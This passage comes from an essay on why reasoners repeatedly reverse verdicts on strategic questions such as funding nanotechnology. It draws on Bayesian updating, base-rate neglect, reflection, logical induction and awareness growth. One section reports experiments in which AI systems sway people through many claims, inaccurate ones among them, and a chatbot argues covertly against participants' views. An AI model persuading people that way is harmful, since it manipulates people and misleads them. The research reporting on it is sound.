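The woman who remembers only the latest report is an extreme case of base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to what one already believed when new evidence arrives. Overreaction, which means treating a piece of evidence as stronger than it is, also produces excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin put both errors into one formula, which builds on earlier work by the economist David Grether:

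new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

If α and β both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. An α below 1 shrinks the old odds towards even, which is base-rate neglect, and a β above 1 exaggerates the evidence, which is overreaction. A β below 1 is underreaction, and an α above 1 exaggerates whatever the person already believed, which Augenblick and Rabin treat as a form of confirmation bias. They let α and β vary with the situation, because the same person may read too much into a handful of observations and too little into several hundred.

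### From 80% to 20%

Suppose a person is 80% sure that an action does good (odds of 4 to 1) and then hears an argument that it does harm. To move her to 20% (odds of 1 to 4), the argument must have a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of harm if she is rational, but only 4 if she forgets her earlier belief completely (α = 0).

If arguments with a ratio of 4 now alternate between harm and good, starting with harm, the rational reasoner drops from 80% to 50%, returns to 80%, and never comes to favour harm. The forgetful one keeps swinging between 80% and 20%. Somebody who remembers her earlier belief but doubles the strength of every argument (β = 2) makes the same swings, because she treats a ratio of 4 as 16.

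These two differ in how they respond to agreement. The table shows how each reasoner's belief changes from 80% after one more argument with a ratio of 4. If such arguments are that reliable, a reasoner at 80% should expect the next one to support her view 68% of the time.

| Reasoner at 80% | After a supporting argument | After an opposing argument | Average | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
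| Rational | 94% | 50% | 80% | 0 |
| Half forgets her prior (α = 0.5) | 89% | 33% | 71% | +0.053 |
| Forgets her prior (α = 0) | 80% | 20% | 61% | +0.115 |
| Doubles the evidence (β = 2) | 98% | 20% | 73% | +0.040 |
| Doubles her prior (α = 2) | 98% | 80% | 93% | −0.075 |
| Halves the evidence (β = 0.5) | 89% | 67% | 82% | −0.011 |

A second argument on the same side leaves the forgetful reasoner no more confident, while the overreactor becomes almost certain. Overreaction pushes beliefs too far in both directions, but a belief at 80% has much more room to fall than to rise, so on average the overreactor still moves back towards 50%.

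Base-rate neglect can also make a person less sure of a view after she hears a weak argument for it, as *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) points out. With α = 0.5, her prior odds of 4 to 1 shrink to 2 to 1 before she counts the new evidence, so a supporting argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 takes her from 80% down to 75%. Anyone who feels less convinced of her position after reading a mediocre defence of it might ask whether the defence revealed a real weakness or merely distracted her from her earlier reasons.

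### How a little forgetting undoes a firm view

Complete forgetting is rare, but partial forgetting compounds because each new argument reduces the weight of all earlier ones. At α = 0.75, an argument has less than a quarter of its original weight after five more arguments.

Two people are each 95% sure that an action does good, and both hear the same alternating arguments with a ratio of 4, starting with one for harm. The rational one moves between 83% and 95% and never changes her verdict. The other, with α = 0.75, moves to 70%, 88%, 53%, 81% and then 43%, so the fifth argument reverses her verdict. After that, she settles into a permanent swing between about 31% and 69%. Neither her initial confidence nor the evidence behind it affects where she ends up.

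Reading more will not settle her beliefs. Benjamin and colleagues show that they always rest on the equivalent of a limited amount of evidence. With α = 0.5, even an endless run of arguments with a ratio of 4, all on the same side, could not take her above 94%. Benjamin and colleagues call one consequence a "learning trap". A person who plans to gather information until she is sure, and who expects to handle it correctly, may never stop. Making the information easier to get can leave her worse off by keeping her in the trap.

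Such a person's verdict also depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. Suppose she gives good and harm 50% each, but splits harm into two equally likely routes, say an arms race and an accident. With α = 0.5, even irrelevant new information moves her to 59% for harm, because taking the square root of each prior favours the side with more entries. If she also split good into three equally likely routes, she would end at 55% for good. Since each rung of a deliberation ladder tends to describe a new route to benefit or disaster, this error could reverse her verdict without any supporting evidence.

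In the classic 1973 experiment on base-rate neglect, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn from a pool of engineers and lawyers. When the pool was 70% engineers, people put the probability that a sketch described an engineer at 55% on average, and when it was 30% engineers, they put it at 50%. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the first case should have been 5.4 times those in the second, but they were only 1.2 times as high. In the formula, that corresponds to an α of roughly 0.12. These people were neglecting a statistic they had just been told, though, and a strategist may be less likely to neglect a conclusion she worked out herself.

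People may also hold on to an earlier conclusion less well if it was vague. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed people a grid of 100 black and white squares, for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds, and asked how likely a randomly chosen square was to be white. The participants then received a test result about that square, which was right 60% or 80% of the time. When they had seen the grid for only a quarter of a second, they gave their own first estimate less weight and the test more, although by Bayes' rule only the average estimate matters, not how sure they are of it. Everybody did the quick version first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Still, most people's prior views on the long-run effects of a technology are more like the estimates made after a quarter of a second than those made after a longer look.

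### How much excess each error produces

Augenblick and Rabin also ran their simulation of twenty reports, each 75% reliable, with biased reasoners. The table gives the normalised excess movement when one of the two exponents differs from 1.

| Value of the exponent | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (weight on the prior) | 2.44 | 1.66 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
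| β (weight on the evidence) | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.27 |

Base-rate neglect produces far more movement than overreaction of a similar size. An α of 0.75 makes movement nearly two and a half times what it should be, while a β of 1.25 adds only about a quarter. The figure for base-rate neglect also rises without limit as the number of reports grows, so it would be even higher for somebody who had followed a question for years. The 1.20 that Augenblick and Rabin found among human forecasters could therefore come from a β of about 1.2 or an α slightly below 0.95.

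They also calculated how much money people would lose through these errors. At each of the twenty reports, a biased person and a rational one trade a contract that pays 1 if the proposition is true, at a price halfway between their beliefs. The person with α = 0.75 loses 1.04 on average, eight times the 0.13 lost by the person with β = 1.25.

An observer cannot tell which error is at work from the normalised figure alone, but movement and uncertainty reduction would each provide a clue if the observer knew what a rational person would have believed. In the long run, base-rate neglect raises movement and lowers uncertainty reduction, because the person keeps losing information she once had. Overreaction raises both, making her beliefs too changeable and leaving her too sure of them, while underreaction lowers both. Strong confirmation bias lowers movement and raises uncertainty reduction.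 With α above 2, she moves towards certainty in the direction of the first report, regardless of later reports, and her beliefs then hardly change until somebody reveals the answer.

### Weak and strong evidence

For decades, laboratory studies mostly found that people change their beliefs too little. Augenblick and colleagues noticed that these studies had hardly ever used weak evidence. Among the 21 relevant papers in the field's main survey, no experiment used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time. In their own experiment, a computer picked one of two decks at random. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades, in mirror-image proportions. Participants saw a single card before stating how likely each deck was. The more common suit's share of the deck ranged from 50.5%, which made the card very weak evidence, to about 95%.

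People overreacted when that proportion was below 60% and underreacted when it was above about two thirds. The switch came at 64%, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers, people treat a ratio of 1.1 as about 1.16, 4 as about 3.1, and 16 as about 6.8.

These distortions look small, but they accumulate. Twenty independent considerations on the same side, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, should multiply the odds by 6.7. Someone who considered them one at a time and misjudged each according to this curve would multiply the odds by 19. Considering them together might reduce the error, since participants who saw three cards at once gave them less weight than a single card of equal total strength.

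However, the curve does not explain a sudden fall from 80% to 20% well. Extended a little beyond the range of the experiment, it implies that a typical participant would need an argument with a likelihood ratio of about 90 to fall that far, when 16 should be enough. So if one essay reverses a strategist's confident view, she has probably either forgotten her earlier reasons or misjudged the essay's strength because of its style, an error that a playing card cannot cause.

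In a later version of the work, Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 basketball fans a sequence of events in an imaginary game and asked for each team's chance of winning. The fans changed their estimates too much after a first-quarter basket, which is weak evidence about the result, and too little after a fourth-quarter basket, which is strong evidence.

The betting prices mentioned earlier fit the same pattern. They overreacted early in events and underreacted later in all five sports that Augenblick and colleagues examined. The probabilities implied by S&P 500 index options moved too much until about ten trading days before the options expired. A strategist predicting the effects of a policy in 2050 is still at an early stage, and nearly all the news she gets is weak evidence, so these results give her reason to suspect that she is overreacting to it.

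Two other lines of research suggest that people will overreact when reasoning about strategy. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model in which people overreact in complex environments because they can attend to only part of what is there. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), participants received the same information for two tasks. They underreacted when inferring the present state of things and overreacted when revising a forecast, which is closer to what a strategist does.

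People also pay too much for weak evidence and buy too little strong evidence. When Augenblick and colleagues sold cards to participants, most people bought at least one from decks where the more common suit made up only 52.5% or 55% of the cards, even though the card was worth less than its price. When the more common suit made up 73%, buying three cards was best, but 81% of people bought fewer. A strategist who did the same would spend too much time on minor considerations and too little on the few studies that could settle a question.

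### Counting one argument several times

Suppose three essays argue that a policy will do harm, and all three rely on the same historian's account of an earlier arms race. If the historian is right about such things 75% of the time, the account has a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who treats the essays as three independent pieces of evidence multiplies her odds by 27. Starting from 50%, she moves to 96% when she should move to 75%.

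Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Chan and colleagues list it among the well-documented departures from Bayes' rule and cite experiments that Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann published in 2019. In the formula, treating n copies of one report as independent is the same as setting β to n, so it causes excess movement, as overreaction does. If the reader eventually learns the truth about the policy, her average movement is 0.45 against a budget of 0.25, a normalised figure of 1.8.

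The arguments on a deliberation ladder are seldom exact copies, but they often share a premise. On the nanotechnology ladder, several rungs depend on the assumption that earlier development leaves less time to prepare, or on its denial. If the reader counts a shared premise separately each time and then learns that it is doubtful, all those arguments weaken at once and her belief swings back a long way. To count a new argument properly, she needs to estimate how much more likely it was to appear if the policy does harm than if it does not, given the arguments she has already heard. An essay that repeats a point everybody in the field has already read is about equally likely to appear either way, so it should barely move her.

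### Looking only for reasons to change the verdict

Someone who has just reached a verdict will often ask what could be wrong with it. On a subject as complicated as nanotechnology, dozens of considerations favour each side, so she'll nearly always find an objection. But if she would have found one whether or not the verdict was right, finding it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If she treats the objection as though it had come up in an impartial search, she may reverse her verdict, look for flaws in the new one, and find some. This can continue for as long as she has the energy to search. Looking for objections is still good practice, as long as she considers how hard she looked when deciding how much weight to give what she finds.

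Other people may also select the evidence a person sees. Benjamin and colleagues analyse a persuader who can either show an audience evidence or keep quiet about it. A rational audience treats silence as evidence against the persuader's case. An audience with base-rate neglect is open to stranger tactics, even if it fully understands the persuader's motives. A persuader who likes what the audience already believes may withhold favourable evidence, because any new evidence would lead the audience to give its existing belief less weight. For the same reason, a persuader who faces a hostile audience may reveal evidence against his own side, so that the audience gives less weight to its earlier reasons for opposing him.

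### What a clever argument is worth

A person can apply Bayes' rule to the fact that she has met a convincing argument, even if she cannot yet judge its content. (The next section covers the dispute over whether arguments count as evidence at all.) Suppose she is 80% sure of a verdict. She thinks a convincing argument against it would turn up 90% of the time if the verdict were wrong, and 60% of the time if it were right, because clever people can argue convincingly for many false conclusions. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so her odds in favor of the verdict should fall from 4:1 to about 2.7:1, which lowers her confidence from 80% to 73%.

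She would need four independent cases of this kind for her confidence to fall below 50%, and seven for it to reach 20%. She learns much more if she searches properly and finds no convincing case for reversal. That would happen 10% of the time if reversal were right and 40% of the time if it were wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of her verdict, and her confidence should rise to 94%.

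The argument depends on the 60% figure, which recent experiments on persuasion suggest is realistic. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a political proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then discussed it in writing, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them. The humans included world champion debaters. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

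If an AI can win over 48% of opponents when its side is wrong, then being won over has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.48, or about 2.1, which would require the AI to win over everyone when its side is right. Someone who starts out 80% confident in the opposing view would therefore be justified in falling no lower than about 66%. The calculation is illustrative, because nobody knows which of the proposals are right, and the debaters chose the ones they could argue for best.

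The participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the other side had made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Persuasion depended on the quantity of claims. The AIs made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AIs to human speed and message length, the AIs made about 12 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters.

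In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. One open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Supporters moved by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, and because they moved in opposite directions, they can't both have been moving towards the truth.

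Another group used a chatbot that mentioned the subject in passing, when relevant, over eight weeks. This moved support by only one point, and participants who received more of these remarks moved no further than the rest. So brief, scattered remarks may be much less dangerous to a strategist than a long, fluent essay packed with claims, which she is likely to read because someone told her it would change her mind.

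### Whether the effects last

Most of the persuasion had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of their open conversation about basic income only immediately afterwards, but in an earlier test, in which the chatbot spoke well of social media, the effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 in three weeks.

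These figures are averages of opinions, not one person's probabilities, so they are not a test for excess movement. But if one person's belief rose by 12.9 percentage points and then fell by 11, it would accumulate 0.029 of movement for a lasting change of less than two points. Someone who read one such essay every few months, on alternating sides, could repeat these swings indefinitely.

The effect may fade because people overreacted at first and then corrected themselves, in which case their later opinion is the better one. Or they may have forgotten good reasons, which is base-rate neglect again, and their earlier opinion was better. A strategist can find out which applies to her by writing down the argument that moved her and rereading it months later. If it no longer persuades her, she overreacted, and if it still does, she had forgotten it. A few weeks may be too short a wait, since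 about 60% of the effect in the social-media test remained after three.

### The danger of ignoring good arguments

A person who worries about these errors might overcorrect and stop listening to arguments. Suppose an argument deserves a ratio of 16, but she dismisses it as clever talk and gives it a ratio of 1.5. She ends up at 73% when she should be at 20%. If she had made the opposite mistake, she would have ended up at 20% when she should have been at 73%. Either mistake adds 0.28 to her squared error on average, so dismissing arguments is no safer than believing them. The card experiment also showed that people already give strong evidence too little weight, and discounting every argument would make that worse.

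How much to discount depends on how far she trusts the source. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, describe a rational person who gives probability τ to the stated account of how a piece of evidence arose and 1 − τ to some other account. She then averages the likelihoods of the two accounts before applying Bayes' rule. For example, an author implies that an argument as good as his would exist 80% of the time if a policy does harm and only 5% of the time if it does good. The reader suspects that he could have written something equally good half the time either way. If she trusts him completely, the ratio is 16. If her trust is 50%, it is

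(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.65/0.275 ≈ 2.4,

and she goes from 80% to 63%, not to 20%. At 90% trust the ratio is about 8, and she goes to 33%. To somebody who assumes that she trusts the author, her caution at 50% would look like severe underreaction.

Noor and Yang also show that incomplete trust can produce a kind of confirmation bias in a perfectly rational person, because a surprising claim is evidence against its source as well as for its conclusion. But a reader would be mistaken to question the motives only of authors she disagrees with. To guard against this, she can decide how much she trusts an author before finding out which side he is on. She can also ask an AI system for the best case on each side. If she finds both cases equally persuasive, their persuasiveness is not much of a guide to which side is right, and she should rely on whatever facts she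 can check herself.

A long run of reversals is a reason to distrust the arguments behind it. Suppose someone starts at 50% on whether funding nanotechnology does good. She also thinks it equally likely that each argument on the subject is independently right 80% of the time, or that the arguments are worthless and point either way at random. She then hears seven arguments in strict alternation, as on Bostrom's ladder, four for funding and three against. That sequence is 3.8 times as likely if the arguments are worthless as if they are 80% reliable, so she should now be 79% sure that they are worthless. Her probability that funding does good should be 56%. If she had simply assumed 80% reliability, her probability would have been 50% after the sixth argument and 80% after the seventh.

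She can therefore react less to each new argument as the arguments accumulate and still remain open-minded. If the eighth argument came from a source with a good record, or led to a prediction she could check, she would have good reason to give it more weight than the first seven.

### Patterns of reversal and what they fit

Most records of changing verdicts fit more than one explanation, including some that involve no reasoning error. The last column lists observations that would help decide between them.

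| Pattern | Explanations it fits | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent flips between about 45% and 55% | Rational updating on a close question; reporting noise | Whether two answers on the same day differ as much |
| Repeated swings between about 80% and 20% | Base-rate neglect; overreaction; rarely, bad luck with the evidence | Whether a second argument on the same side adds confidence |
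| A view grows weaker after a poor argument in its favour | Base-rate neglect; the argument exposed a real weakness | Whether rereading her earlier reasons restores her confidence |
| Near certainty after several similar essays, then a collapse | Double counting; the loss of a premise that really was central | Whether the essays had independent sources |
| Every search for objections ends in a reversal | One-sided search; a first verdict reached too quickly | Whether an equally hard search for support finds as much |
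| A large change that fades over months | Temporary overreaction; forgetting good reasons | Whether the original argument still persuades on rereading |
| One large reversal, then stability | Strong evidence; confirmation bias in favour of the new view | Whether good opposing arguments still move her a little |
| No reversals despite strong objections | Justified distrust of the sources; underreaction; confirmation bias | Whether she discounts welcome arguments as heavily |
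| The net-value estimate flips but the probability of doing good is steady | New information about the size of the stakes | Whether the stakes sometimes turn out smaller than she thought |

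## Whether the test applies to arguments without new data

A person on a deliberation ladder may learn nothing new about the world and only think harder about facts she already had. Standard probability theory doesn't model this, because it assumes that a reasoner has already drawn every consequence of what she knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

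A reasoner who already knows everything that follows from her evidence never changes her mind just by thinking. Everybody else does, and philosophers disagree about whether the limits on belief movement and reversals still apply to them.

### Reflection and the bookmaker

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that a rational person defers to her own later opinion. He called the principle reflection:

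P(A, given that my later probability for A will be r) = r.

Averaging over the possible values of r gives the martingale property. The principle places no condition on why the opinion changes, so it covers changes that come from thinking as well as those that come from new information.

Van Fraassen supported the reflection principle with a betting argument. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that funding nanotechnology does good, and certain that after a week of thought she will be only 20% sure. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 80 cents that pays a dollar if funding does good. A week later he buys it back for 20 cents. She loses 60 cents whether or not funding does good, and the bookmaker can do this without knowing anything about nanotechnology.

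The trick also works if she is unsure whether she will change her mind. Say she thinks there is an even chance that her estimate will fall to 20%, but that funding would still be 70% likely to do good if it did. The bookmaker sells her the ticket for 70 cents and promises a refund if her estimate doesn't fall. If it does, he buys the ticket back for 20 cents and she loses 50 cents. He adds a side bet, which she considers fair, that pays her 25 cents if her estimate falls and costs her 25 cents if it doesn't. She now loses 25 cents either way.

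Critics answered with cases like that of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would derange him and so should not have adopted in advance the opinions he would hold while listening. The philosopher David Christensen added that a bookmaker can profit in the same way from a married couple who disagree, though neither need be irrational. A sure loss shows that two sets of opinions conflict, but not which of them is at fault. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) describes van Fraassen's view that a person who states a probability is making a commitment, not just describing her state of mind. On that view, announcing 80% while expecting to say 20% next week is like making a promise you expect to break. Van Fraassen (1995) defended a more general principle without relying on the betting argument.

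I think reflection survives these objections as a rule for people who have no particular reason to distrust their later selves. A strategist who expects to reverse her verdict but refuses to adjust her confidence now needs as good a reason to distrust her later self as Ulysses had to distrust himself under the sirens' influence. But her past reversals alone don't violate the principle. She violates it only if she should expect more reversals and her present confidence doesn't account for them.

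### A sum that nobody has worked out

People can satisfy reflection while knowing very little, even about arithmetic, so it is not an unreasonable demand that only a perfect reasoner could meet.

Suppose someone wants to know whether the 1,001st and 1,002nd decimals of π add up to at least ten. Before calculating them, she can treat all hundred pairs of digits as equally likely. The sum is ten or more in 45 of them, so she starts at 45%. She then calculates the first digit. If it is 8, eight of the ten possible second digits bring the sum to at least ten, and her belief rises to 80%. If it is 2, her belief falls to 20%. The ten beliefs she might reach are 0%, 10% and so on up to 90%, and their average is the 45% she started with. Her expected movement is 0.0825, which equals the average fall in her uncertainty, from 0.2475 to 0.165.

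The digits are 3 and 8, so her belief goes from 45% to 30% to 100%. She has received no data, only the results of her own calculation. The digits of π are fixed, so "on average" must mean across many questions of the same kind. If she answered a thousand of them and her movement was well above her uncertainty reduction, she would be mishandling the digits.

The example shows that a limited reasoner can satisfy the martingale property, but it works because she can list the possible results of the next step. Nobody can list the possible next arguments about nanotechnology, so the property may be much harder to satisfy on questions of strategy.

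### Limited reasoners and patient bettors

Philosophers had begun to relax the theory's requirements long before anyone tested it on belief streams. In a 1967 essay, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, Ian Hacking considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking proposed letting logical relations constrain her beliefs only once she knows about them. The statistician I. J. Good, who had recognised the problem by 1950, later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone. One of his main examples was chess, where a player's estimate of a position changes with analysis even though the pieces have not moved.

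These proposals allow people to change their minds by thinking, but barely limit how they do so. Someone who swung between 80% and 20% would break none of Hacking's rules if each belief fit what she had worked out by then. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the rules does not settle what her probabilities should be before she finds a proof.

In their own answer, Garrabrant and colleagues treat a probability as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if a statement is true. A logical inductor is a sequence of daily sets of such prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program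 can produce such prices, although the program is far too slow to use.

A logical inductor's prices therefore cannot keep swinging by a fixed amount forever. If the price of a ticket fell below 20 cents and rose above 80 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one ticket at each low and sell it at the next high. He would earn at least 60 cents a round without ever holding more than one ticket, so his profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor also has an approximate martingale property, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "no expected net update". Over an endless series of questions, its price today comes to match the price it expects on a later day.

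But none of this limits the number of reversals in the short run. A thousand rounds would earn the trader about 600 dollars, which is a finite sum. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing a logical inductor's prices arbitrarily on any finite number of days still leaves a logical inductor, so it could swing between 80% and 20% every day for a thousand years before settling down. No program can calculate, for every provable statement, a date after which the price will stay close to a dollar. A computer could use such a program to decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible.

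A short-run limit requires a further assumption about how soon the reasoner gives weight to the simple trader. Suppose several advisers bet against one another with a fixed pot of money, and the price represents their joint opinion. One adviser starts with 1% of the pot and always stakes everything on the next reversal. Each swing between 80% and 20% multiplies his money by four, as in the earlier betting test, so after three swings he owns 64% of the pot. A fourth swing is impossible because it would give him more money than the pot contains. His own bets would have moved the price towards one half long before then.

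A strategist who has reversed six times has therefore not broken any rule of logical induction. I still don't think limited reasoning power is much of an excuse for her. Working out whether faster nanotechnology would help humanity might take centuries of thought, but she can notice in a few seconds that she has changed sides six times. Like the trader who profits from her reversals, she can spot the pattern without understanding the subject.

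### True statements in a chosen order

Someone else may be choosing which arguments she hears. The researcher Abram Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* how a speaker can manipulate a mathematician's beliefs by proving selected theorems. *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains that if a computer program updates its beliefs about logic by Bayes' rule, a speaker who tells it only truths can drive those beliefs up and down as many times as he likes.

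A mathematician is 50% sure of a conjecture A. The speaker finds an unrelated true statement B, which she also considers 50% likely, and tells her only that "A or B" is a theorem. "A or B" is certain if A is true and has a probability of one half if A is false, so her odds on A double and she moves to 67%. A second theorem like this takes her to 80%. The speaker then switches to theorems of the form "C or not-A", where C is another such truth, and each one halves her odds. Four of these bring her down to 20%, and four more of the first kind take her back up to 80%. The speaker can keep doing this as long as he has new unrelated truths to use.

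Every statement is true and every calculation is correct, but she makes the same mistake as in a one-sided search for objections. The speaker could have found a suitable B whether or not A was true, so his announcement should not change her belief in A.

In a remedy found by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, the reasoner assigns probabilities to the sequence of announcements as well as to the statements themselves. She treats each announcement as a random draw from the statements consistent with the earlier ones, and she updates on the fact that it was drawn. Any undecided statement might be announced next, so its probability can never fall below the chance of that happening. Her beliefs then converge, and where they end up depends only on which statements she eventually hears, not on their order. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* notes that logical inductors have similar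 protection, though they are not exactly Bayesian.

Frequent reversals may thus be due more to how a strategist gets her arguments than to how she reasons about them. If the arguments come from people trying to persuade her, or from a friend who always supplies the best reply to her current view, each step can look sound even though the sequence as a whole misleads her. She would do better to ask why she is hearing a particular argument at that point.

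### Possibilities that had no probability

A crucial consideration often introduces a possibility the person has never thought of. Bayes' rule multiplies odds she already holds, and she holds none for that possibility. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes that orthodox Bayesianism does not determine how she should react.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a partial answer called reverse Bayesianism. When a person becomes aware of something new, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. Suppose she thinks nanotechnology is 80% likely to do good and 20% likely to do harm. She then realises that it might do harm by arriving before superintelligent machines that could have controlled it. If she gives this new route to harm a probability of x, the probabilities of the old possibilities shrink to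 0.8(1 − x) and 0.2(1 − x), which keeps their ratio at 4 to 1.

The rule doesn't determine x, so it allows any reversal, but a confident reversal requires a large x. To fall from 80% to 20%, she has to give the new possibility a probability of 75% as soon as she hears about it. To climb back to 80%, she must do the same for a new route to benefit. After six such reversals, the possibilities she started with hold only 1/4,096 of her probability, which equals the reversal bound for six swings. She therefore now considers her original picture of the subject almost entirely irrelevant.

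Philosophers have found faults in the rule too. Someone might think a disaster would be equally likely to come from an accident or from misuse, with terrorism the only misuse she has thought of. She then realises that governments might also misuse the technology. If she keeps accident and terrorism equally likely, accident must become less likely than misuse, so she cannot preserve both of her original ratios. Anna Mahtani argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results in general, and that we have to consider a person's dispositions towards propositions she is not yet aware of. Steele and Stefánsson examine in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* whether Bayesian principles extend to such cases. According to the announcement of a talk at Stockholm University on their joint work, they conclude that the rule is not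 generally fitting but a narrower version is. Roussos proposes that people first revise their list of possibilities and then extend their probabilities to it.

Other versions allow more drastic changes. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out possibilities the person had taken seriously. Schipper (2025) describes someone who holds several sets of probabilities and acts on the one she trusts most. A new idea may lead her to discard the set she was using.

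Schipper suggests that this suits transformative experiences, but it can also make a person's beliefs very unstable. Suppose she has 51% confidence in a view on which funding is 80% likely to do good, and 49% in a view on which it is 20% likely. If a new idea reverses those weights, she jumps from 80% to 20%, whereas averaging the two views would have moved her only from 50.6% to 49.4%. Someone who adopts one sweeping view after another could confidently reverse her position many times this way, and her excess movement would show how much uncertainty she was leaving out of her reports.

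Growing awareness also weakens the betting argument. According to *Open-minded updatelessness*, people who discover new possibilities cannot, in general, both have plans that are best from their original perspective and be impossible to exploit. A bookmaker's profit is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality when new ideas are involved.

### Saving some probability for the unforeseen

The route to harm may be new to the woman, but she already had an opinion on whether funding nanotechnology does good on balance before she heard about superintelligence. "Good on balance" and "not good on balance" cover every route she might ever think of, so a new route only subdivides possibilities she already had. Some defenders of orthodox Bayesianism hold that all growth of awareness is a refinement of this kind. Whether or not they are right in general, this seems right for yes-or-no verdicts, so reflection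 still applies to such verdicts.

She can therefore set aside some probability for considerations she has not thought of. Suppose the arguments she knows would make her 90% sure that funding does good, but she thinks there is a 60% chance that something unforeseen will decide the matter, and she has no idea which way. Her probability should then be 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%. If the next consideration turns her against funding, her probability falls from 66% rather than from 90%.

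How large should this reserve be? The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a similar approach for longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. They suggest treating everything unforeseen as one catch-all possibility with its own probability and value. They compare people today to would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have promoted Christianity by force because they had no idea of the benefits of science. Those people were badly wrong, but they could still have acted as well as their knowledge allowed. Critics respond that Greaves and MacAskill give no way to value the catch-all. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson recommend looking at the unforeseen consequences of similar past decisions, but there is little evidence of how any decision turned out over thousands of years.

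I think this objection matters less than it seems to when we test a strategist. She can count in her own records how often a new consideration overturned her verdict, without knowing how the far future turns out. If four of the last five important considerations reversed her view, she has a reason to make the reserve large. The first reversal, and perhaps the second, may have been impossible to foresee, but by the sixth she should have expected a reversal, even if she couldn't predict which consideration would cause it. The reserve is less useful for net-value estimates, because the value of what she hasn't foreseen has no natural maximum.

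DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, goes further. He argues that people who care equally about everybody, including those in the distant future, cannot say which of two strategies is better once they allow for what they have not thought of, and that they cannot assume unforeseen benefits and harms cancel out. History gives some reason to expect that people overlook the harms of new technology more easily than its benefits, but they may also notice objections to acting more readily than objections to doing nothing, and nobody knows how to weigh these two biases.

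Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's position might say that the probability of doing good lies between 20% and 80%. She gives no single number, so the test has no belief stream to measure. Her range is also so wide that a modest new argument will not change her view. His position therefore does not justify repeated reversals. If he is right, a person who keeps reversing should have declined to give a verdict from the start.

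### Evidence that is hard to read

Dorst poses the strongest challenge to the martingale property, arguing that rational people need not satisfy it even when they trust their later selves. He rejects the assumption that a rational person always knows what her evidence supports, and he calls evidence ambiguous when she can't be sure what it supports.

The word puzzles he uses in his own work show how ambiguity can shift a belief in a predictable direction. Suppose a woman will be shown a string of letters with gaps, and a coin toss decides whether an English word fits it. If a word fits, she sees it and becomes certain. If none does, she can't rule out that she has missed something obvious, so she gives "there is a word" a probability of one third. Before she looks, her belief is 50%, but she can calculate that her average later belief will be (100% + 33%)/2, or about 67%.

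Looking at the puzzle is still good for her, because her belief moves towards the truth in both cases and she will never bet worse than before. This meets a requirement called the value of evidence, which says that a person should never expect to make worse decisions by using her later beliefs in place of her present ones. Dorst proves in *Rational Polarization* that if rational changes of belief are those that meet this requirement, a predictable shift can be rational if and only if the evidence is ambiguous.

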